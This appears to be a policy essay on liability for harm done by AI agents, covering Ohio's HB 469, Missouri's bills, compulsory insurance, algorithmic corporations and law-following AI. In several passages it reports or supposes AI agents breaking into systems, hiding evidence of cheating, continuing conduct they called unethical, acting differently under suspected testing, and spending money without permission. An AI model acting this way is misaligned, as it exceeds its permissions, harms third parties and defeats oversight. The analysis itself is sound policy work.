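No study seems to have measured whether AI deployers relocate in response to liability rules, though the claim that they will is common in debates over legislation. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would stop AI systems from owning property and make owners or users responsible for the harm their systems cause. *Married to the Wrong Idea*, an attack on the bill by the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center, predicts that "capital and talent will naturally flow" to Utah, Texas, Montana, Wyoming and Florida, but gives no figures on companies that have moved.

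Its choice of states weakens the prediction. Utah already stops businesses from blaming generative AI when they break its consumer protection laws. And if a company moved to Texas, someone its agent had harmed in Ohio could usually still sue it in Ohio under Ohio law. To avoid such claims, the company would have to stop serving or affecting people in Ohio, which would cost it much more than changing its address.

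Some companies have moved or withdrawn because of regulators' orders. In December 2016, California cancelled the registrations of 16 of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in March 2018. The move exposed different people to the risk but did not shield Uber's assets from claims, and the company settled with Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after an order from the country's privacy regulator. Neither company was responding to a change in liability or trying to hide.

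Researchers could use California's AB 316 to measure the effect of liability, since it took effect on a known date in only one state. They could look for AI services that stopped accepting Californian customers after January 2026, or began serving them through newly formed subsidiaries, and compare these services with the ones the same companies offer in other states. Counting companies that left California would be a poor test, because the law can apply to a company in Nevada whose agent harms a Californian.

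## Proposed remedies: reaching parent companies, requiring insurance, or making the AI itself answerable

Ohio's House Bill 469 would stop AI systems from owning property and set out when a victim can make a parent company pay for harm done by its AI subsidiary. Other proposals are to require deployers to buy insurance, to put the AI in charge of a company whose assets victims can seize, or to build AI systems that obey the law no matter who owns them.

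### Ohio's rule on parent companies

Representative Thad Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes its aim as outlawing "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, though the bill's ban on marrying an AI got most of the attention.

Section 1357.06 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm from an AI system, even if someone misused the system. The freight broker would therefore be responsible for its agent disabling the port terminal. The developer would be liable for defects, as under ordinary product liability law, but not for a customer's misuse unless the victim proved negligence or a design defect.

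It isn't clear whether a careful broker would have to pay. The word "responsibility" suggests strict liability. But section 1357.07 adds that an owner who fails to supervise an AI system properly may be negligent, which would hardly matter if the owner were liable even without negligence. The definition of an owner also includes anyone who "creates" an AI system, so a victim could argue that the developer is an owner too.

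Section 1357.11 deals with parent companies, "controlling entities" and "key stakeholders", a term the bill doesn't define. They are not liable through veil-piercing unless the victim shows at least one of these:

- Someone intentionally gave an AI subsidiary or shell company too little capital, to avoid paying damages.
- Someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
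- The parent, controlling entity or key stakeholder directly controlled the AI's development, deployment or risk decisions while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

On a generous reading, this widens Ohio law considerably. Under *Belvedere v. R.E. Roark* (1993), a victim must show that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no separate will, used that control to commit fraud or an illegal act, and so caused the loss. Ohio's Supreme Court added "similarly unlawful" acts in *Dombroski v. WellPoint* (2008), but told judges to reserve veil-piercing for extreme misconduct. Giving a subsidiary only $1 million is legal, so under current law the $20 million broker would probably avoid liability if it kept proper accounts. Under the bill, a victim would have to prove only one of three grounds, none of which requires fraud or complete control.

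But the section is worded as a protection for parents. It bars liability "unless" the victim proves one of the grounds, but does not require the parent to pay once one is proved. A court could require victims to prove one of the grounds and then also meet the *Belvedere* test, which would leave them worse off than they are now. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for Ohio's legislators, also describes the section as a limit on parents' liability, using the phrase "may only be held liable". And the section applies only to "violations of the provisions of this chapter", so it might not affect an ordinary negligence claim.

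The section's last paragraph, however, forbids companies to use the liability protections in Ohio law to evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI. Read literally, this would nearly abolish limited liability for such harm and leave the three grounds with no purpose. The bill needs a sentence stating that a parent company is liable for the unpaid damages once the victim proves any of the grounds.

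Even then, the terminal would struggle to prove why the parent had put only $1 million into the subsidiary. The parent could reply that a company with a rented agent needs no more than that to operate. An email about avoiding damages would prove the motive, but a well-advised parent won't write one. The ground about deflecting liability is easier to prove, since owners often form subsidiaries for that purpose. If courts regularly accepted that ground, the bill could change behaviour without many victims having to win. On the earlier figures, the parent takes the $200,000 precaution once it sees more than a one-in-six chance of having to pay what its subsidiary can't.

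Holding a parent company liable on the ground of direct control could discourage it from supervising its subsidiary. A parent that reviews the agent's permissions every month is making risk decisions, which it could avoid by leaving everything to the subsidiary. The major petrochemical firms stayed out of their contractors' safety training for a similar reason. The danger is reduced because the victim must also show that the parent was trying to shield itself, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the parent to stay out of the subsidiary's risk decisions.

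The bill provides no remedy against the two-year-old broker that has only $1 million because it never raised more. The broker has no parent company to sue, and nobody undercapitalised it to avoid paying damages.

### What happened in Missouri

Missouri's version was clearer. Under the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746 -- Artificial Intelligence*, a court "may pierce the corporate veil" on the same three grounds if an AI system caused significant harm. That wording gives judges a power rather than protecting parent companies, although "may" would have left judges free not to use it.

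The first committee to consider the veil-piercing rule dropped it. The resulting bill, the Missouri General Assembly's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769*, also lets a company demonstrate proper oversight by following the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Doing so would spare the company punitive damages even for gross negligence. The framework is voluntary guidance on how to identify and manage risks, and it prescribes few specific safeguards. A broker could document the danger of giving its agent a terminal's password, follow the recommended process, and hand over the password anyway.

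The substitute also appears to contain a drafting error. It states that wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer", and the official summary repeats this wording. The drafters presumably meant to protect the deployer. As written, the clause could excuse developers from liability for their own wrongdoing.

According to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769 -- Artificial Intelligence*, the committee approved the substitute 10 to 0, after a hearing at which nobody spoke against the original bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records another vote in favour, 9 to 0, on 30 March 2026. The bill went no further, and Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) reports that the only AI provision to pass the legislature that year banned companies from advertising AI as able to provide therapy.

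A related bill, SB 1012, got closer to becoming law. It passed the Missouri Senate on 6 May, but a House committee voted against it on 12 May (FastDemocracy, *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*). In testimony that the technology trade group NetChoice submitted that day, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, Bos (2026) called the bill's liability regime "untenable" and predicted that it would stifle innovation.

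The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings and no vote. At the last hearing, in November 2025, the technology association TechNet testified against the bill. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of December 2026.

### What compulsory insurance would have to cover

Neither state's bill requires an AI company to have a minimum amount of capital or insurance. Under such a requirement, no one has to establish why a company is poor. Texas made its small oil producers post bonds without asking whether they had meant to avoid paying to plug their wells, and the producers' environmental record improved.

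Suppose the law required the $1 million broker to insure against the damage its agent does to outsiders. The precaution still costs $200,000 and cuts the yearly risk of a $10 million outage from 10% to 2%. The table shows how much taking the precaution would save the broker each year in premiums and expected losses to its own assets, assuming premiums equal expected claims.

| Insurance | Yearly premium | Saving from taking care | Takes the precaution? |
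|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $80,000 | No |
| $10 million, priced by risk | $200,000 with care, $1 million without | $800,000 | Yes |
| $10 million, same price for everyone | The same either way | Nothing | No |
| $1 million, priced by risk | $20,000 with care, $100,000 without | $160,000 | No |

Insurance that covers the full loss, with a premium based on risk, gives a poor broker the same motive to take care as a rich one. The insurer could have to pay $10 million, so it charges a riskier broker a higher premium.

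Full insurance at a flat premium is worse for safety than no insurance, because the broker no longer risks even its own $1 million. An insurer that foresees this has to charge everyone $1 million. Suppose a more valuable agent would earn its deployer $600,000 a year. With care, it costs society $400,000 and is worth running, but the deployer won't run it if the premium is $1 million. The insurer could add a deductible, but it would have to exceed $2.5 million to make the precaution worthwhile for the broker, who has only $1 million.

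A requirement of $1 million in cover is too low even if the insurer prices it perfectly. It raises the total at stake to $2 million, $1 million each from the insurer and the broker, but the precaution is worthwhile only when more than $2.5 million is at stake. With a shell entity that has almost no assets, just the insurer's $1 million would be at stake. Low cover at a flat price could also make smaller accidents more likely, because the policy would cover all of a $500,000 accident that the broker would otherwise pay for itself.

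Legislatures tend to set low insurance minimums and leave them unchanged. The New York taxi that hit John Walkovszky carried the required $10,000 of coverage, and the court treated that figure as a reason not to make the taxi's owner pay more.

### Insurers' exclusions and new AI policies

Compulsory insurance needs insurers who will sell enough cover and can tell careful deployers from careless ones. In 2025 and 2026, many American insurers moved towards excluding AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a September paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions and that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of the requests.

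The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Other insurers have been more tentative; AIG, for example, got permission to use an exclusion but had no current plans to do so. Verisk, which writes much of the industry's standard wording, confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

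Older policies may still cover an agent by accident, because they neither mention nor exclude AI. A July 2026 industry report that Allen cites found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" cover. This doesn't help safety much, since an insurer that hasn't noticed a risk can't charge careless policyholders more. It also means that the victim's payment may depend on a dispute over definitions. For example, some cyber policies cover the acts of a "user". If that means an employee or contractor, an agent that breaks into a terminal may not count as one.

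New policies are appearing, though they are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Either limit is enough for the terminal's $10 million, provided the policy covers intrusions. AIUC insures only customers that meet its safety standard for agents, and outside testers check them every quarter. Checks of this sort let an insurer price by risk. Since 2024, the insurer AXA XL has offered an AI add-on for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for those that use someone else's service. It would not cover the broker, which rents its agent.

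Insurers have good reasons to be cautious, beyond the difficulty of seeing what customers do. Allen lists AI losses ranging from the C$812 that Air Canada paid to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so the average is a poor guide to the size of any one claim. Many customers could also suffer losses at the same time. If 100 careful brokers rent the same agent and each pays a $200,000 premium, insurers collect $20 million a year, enough to cover the two $10 million outages they expect. If one bad update makes every agent disable a terminal in the same week, they owe $1 billion, or 50 years of premiums.

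Insurers would also find it hard to recover their payouts from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months' fees, and Allen notes that other leading developers have similar terms. An insurer that pays a claim for the broker generally gets only the rights the broker had. If the broker paid $50,000 a year for its agent, the insurer could recover at most $50,000 under the contract, even if a defect in the model caused the outage. British car insurers don't face this limit, because they can claim from anyone who was liable to the victim. A compulsory scheme for AI agents should copy that rule, or the developer would have little reason to fix defects that only it can fix.

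People disagree about whether insurers make their customers safer. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers profit from reducing risk, citing car insurers that offer safety training and use devices to monitor driving. Insurers could use an agent's log the same way. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* points to cyber insurers, which ask customers about their safeguards and cut premiums for good ones. But Allen cites a study of the same market by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and arguably financed criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. Their findings suggest that competition alone won't get insurers to check how a broker uses its agent.

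### Four proposals for an insurance market

Allen recommends that governments help to build the market:

- NIST would run a confidential database of AI incidents, and a new law would require companies to report severe ones.
- State and federal officials would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, and make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
- The federal government would prepare to cover catastrophic losses, above layers paid for by individual companies and then by the industry.
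- Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against safety standards.

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the verification idea, funded the paper. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the insurance market needs much help. They argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies pay some claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyber risk.

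The database seems the most useful of the four, because insurers can't price by risk without knowing how often agents cause harm. Allen models it on an American aviation system that removes names from reports and gives people who file them some protection from penalties. That would make it less risky for a deployer to look for its agents' mistakes. But an anonymous report wouldn't identify whose agent had broken in, so the terminal would still need another way to find the broker.

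Verification is riskier, because the reward for passing can be protection from lawsuits. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 for a voluntary trial starting in July 2027, in which verification will carry a defined weight as evidence in court. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was in committee in early August, goes much further. A court would presume that a verified company wasn't liable for harm in the category the verifier had checked. The victim could overcome this only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or later concealed serious risks. Carelessness wouldn't be enough, so the terminal might collect nothing from a careless broker that had been verified, instead of the $1 million it would get now.

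Ohio's legislators have been considering one bill that would make deployers responsible for their AI's harm and another that would excuse many of them if their AI had been verified. Gabriel Weil objects that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and that Ohio's bill bans their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules help, but a verifier would still lose customers by being strict, and it wouldn't have to pay when an agent it had verified did damage. An insurer would have to pay, so verification seems safer as a way to get a lower premium than as a way to escape liability.

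The federal backstop would pay only in a disaster. In one sketch that Allen quotes, companies would cover roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool would pay tens of billions more before the government paid anything. The terminal's loss is far too small to reach the backstop, but having one could make insurers less afraid of 100 terminals failing in the same week.

None of Allen's four proposals would require anyone to buy insurance. Allen mainly wants to help businesses adopt AI, and the lack of cover is a real obstacle for those with assets to protect. But the $1 million broker has no reason to buy cover for losses it would never pay. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the insurance required for nuclear power. Allen objects that America has about a hundred reactors, all under one regulator, while tens of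 thousands of businesses have built AI into their work. If legislators required insurance before the market was ready, any use of AI that insurers excluded would in effect be banned. Allen's proposals are therefore better as preparation for a compulsory scheme than as a substitute for one.

A compensation fund could pay victims whom insurance doesn't cover. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes no-fault funds among the options for harm by AI agents. Such funds suit losses too small to sue over, such as the $31.43 that OpenAI's Operator agent spent on groceries without a reporter's permission. A fund could also pay the terminal when nobody can trace the agent. But if every deployer pays the same levy, the fund, like a flat premium, doesn't reward safer deployers.

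### Companies run by AI agents

Insurers can't price an agent's risk if nobody knows whose agent it is. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

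The law first has to identify the person behind the agents. Arbel and colleagues argue that it will also have to tell the agents themselves apart, which they call "thick" identification. They say even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, so the law should give the agent its own incentive to behave. A penalty works only if it falls on the software whose goals led to the harm. But agents can copy themselves, merge, work with other companies' models and disappear within minutes. It isn't obvious, for example, whether 17 copies with the same goal are one agent or 17.

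One proposal is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The agent in charge would have a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent could check its permissions in a public registry. Anything an agent did with valid credentials would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp couldn't argue in its defense that the agent had been acting for its own purposes.

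The agents would be careful because they would depend on the A-corp's money for the computing power they need to pursue any goal. If the A-corp had to pay damages, its agents could do less. The agent in charge would therefore share control only with agents whose goals matched its own, and would monitor the rest. If it chose badly, the A-corp would run out of money. No one applying the law would have to decide how many agents there were.

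Holding an A-corp liable influences its AI agents only if their goals depend on the company's future. An agent whose only goal is to book today's unloading slot loses nothing if the A-corp pays damages in two years. Arbel and colleagues expect competition and training to favour agents that protect their A-corp's resources, but nobody has tested that in a market.

A-corps would help most with anonymous deployers. A broker that can pay for the whole outage skips the precaution if the terminal has less than a 25% chance of identifying the broker, so a registry that raised the chance from 20% to 90% would lead the broker to take it. But an agent that breaks in doesn't show its credentials. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate an A-corp has, in law, "done nothing", so a break-in might not count as anyone's act. They would eventually make registration compulsory and penalise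 businesses that deal with unregistered agents. If companies that rent out computing power had to check credentials too, investigators could trace the agent through its supplier.

The plan is much weaker on thin capital. Arbel and colleagues would give the human owners limited liability by default, and they don't appear to require any minimum capital. An A-corp with $1 million would then face the same choice as the broker. A rational agent protecting the company's assets would skip the $200,000 precaution because it would save the company only $80,000.

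Competition could make this worse. Suppose one owner has 100 A-corps with $1 million each, and none of them takes the precaution. The owner saves $20 million a year. Ten of the A-corps cause outages, compared with two if all had been careful, so the owner loses eight more companies and the $8 million they held. The owner is still $12 million ahead and can register replacements. Outsiders suffer another $80 million of harm and recover only $8 million of it. Although such a market drives out A-corps that waste their own money, it also rewards A-corps for skipping precautions when outsiders bear most of the harm.

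Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability on three grounds. First, owners can still lose what they invested, and courts can pierce the veil of an A-corp with too little capital. Second, making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented would deter nothing. Third, limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps instead of anonymous agents.

The last point is the strongest, at least while registration is voluntary. Courts rarely pierce the corporate veil for thin capital alone, and did not in Walkovszky. An owner who can't prevent a particular accident can still decide how many agents to run, and strict liability is meant to influence that decision. Arbel and colleagues accept that experience might justify more liability for owners, up to removing the limit altogether. They also mention that an owner could withdraw an A-corp's assets as dividends and then close it, though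 they raise this as a problem for the AI, not for its victims.

As proposed, A-corps would make the responsible company easier to find, but that company would normally have little money. The registry could fix this by requiring proof of insurance before registering an A-corp and showing the amount of cover beside each agent's permissions. The terminal could then block any agent with less than $10 million of cover.

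An Ohio bill would rule out making the AI itself answerable. It would void the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of any company.

### AI that follows the law

The remedies so far all rely on someone's financial liability to influence an AI agent. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe et al.) argues that this is a weak restraint on a capable agent, even if its owner can pay damages. An agent that wants to benefit its owner will try to reduce the owner's expected liability, which it can do either by obeying the law or by not getting caught.

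Suppose breaking into a terminal's system would earn the broker $100,000, but the broker would owe $500,000 if the terminal traced the break-in. With a 60% chance of being traced, the expected cost is $300,000, so the agent leaves the system alone. If the agent can erase its tracks and cut the chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to $50,000 and the break-in becomes profitable. Liability then gives the agent a reason to hide break-ins instead of avoiding them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days trying to conceal their cheating, though nobody has shown that they did so because of liability.

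If only its owner can be held liable, an agent also faces less legal pressure than a human employee, since a victim can sue the employee as well as the employer. O'Keefe's central argument is that vicarious liability can restrain an agent only if the agent can already judge whether an act is unlawful. If it can, developers may as well build it to refuse unlawful acts directly. Hiding the evidence makes an owner less likely to pay, but the act is still illegal, so an agent that cared about the law itself would gain nothing by hiding the evidence.

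This approach also avoids the judgment-proof problem, because an agent that won't break into a terminal is as safe when a $1 million subsidiary deploys it as when a $20 million company does.

Getting an agent to behave this way is harder. An agent may know a rule and still break it. Some of OpenAI's agents called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical" but continued anyway. Developers can test for such behaviour, but an agent may act differently when it suspects a test. Someone who downloads a model can also retrain it to ignore the law, and deployers with little to lose have the least reason to refrain.

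The law is often unclear. A ban on entering a computer system without permission is fairly easy to apply, but a duty to take reasonable care is harder because the answer may depend on what a jury decides years later. An agent in Ohio that books a truck in Mexico for a Dutch customer may have to follow three countries' rules. Some governments' laws also require things that most people would consider wrong. If the agent refuses whenever it is unsure, customers will switch to one that doesn't. Developers could start with serious, well-defined offences, such as hacking and fraud, and leave negligence to ordinary liability.

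Building agents to follow the law can prevent harm that liability fails to deter, but it can't replace liability, because even a very obedient agent will make mistakes and the terminal will still need someone to pay for them.

### What small, honest deployers would pay

Suppose a brokerage has two founders and one AI agent, which quotes prices to shippers and can't log into anyone else's system. If the worst the agent can do is make $100,000 of bad promises, and the chance of that is 2% a year, the expected harm is $2,000 a year.

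Ohio's veil-piercing rule could threaten the founders of a small company more than the distant parent company it seems to be aimed at. The founders make every decision about the agent, so they have "direct control" almost by definition. A victim would still have to show that they were "attempting to shield" themselves behind layers of companies, but could make that accusation against many owners who had formed a company for ordinary reasons. Even if the founders won, they might spend more on lawyers than the agent earned in a year. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting owners whose company carried adequate insurance.

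A blanket requirement of $10 million in cover would be worse. A fair premium for this agent is $2,000, but an insurer might spend $15,000 to work that out. A large broker could spread the same $15,000 over 50 identical agents, at $300 each. Verification and Missouri's NIST standard also favor big companies, which already employ people to handle the paperwork.

If A-corps were compulsory, registering might be cheap, but the brokerage would also have to check the credentials of every agent it dealt with. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a business that fails to check could share liability for harm the agent causes, so a two-person firm that accepted one booking from an unregistered agent might owe more than it was worth. Arbel and colleagues also offer a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

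Law-following AI would probably cost small deployers the least, because the developer would do the work once and spread the cost over all its customers. The brokerage would pay slightly more to rent its agent and lose some business when the agent mistakenly refused a lawful booking. It would also get a safer agent without having to judge the model's safety itself.

Legislators could make compulsory insurance more affordable by tying the required cover to what an agent can access. An agent that only quotes prices might need $100,000 of cover, while one with a login to a port's scheduling system might need $10 million. An insurer can check a list of permissions much more easily than it can judge how carefully a company supervises its software. Companies would also have a reason to remove any access their agents didn't need, which is one of the cheapest precautions.
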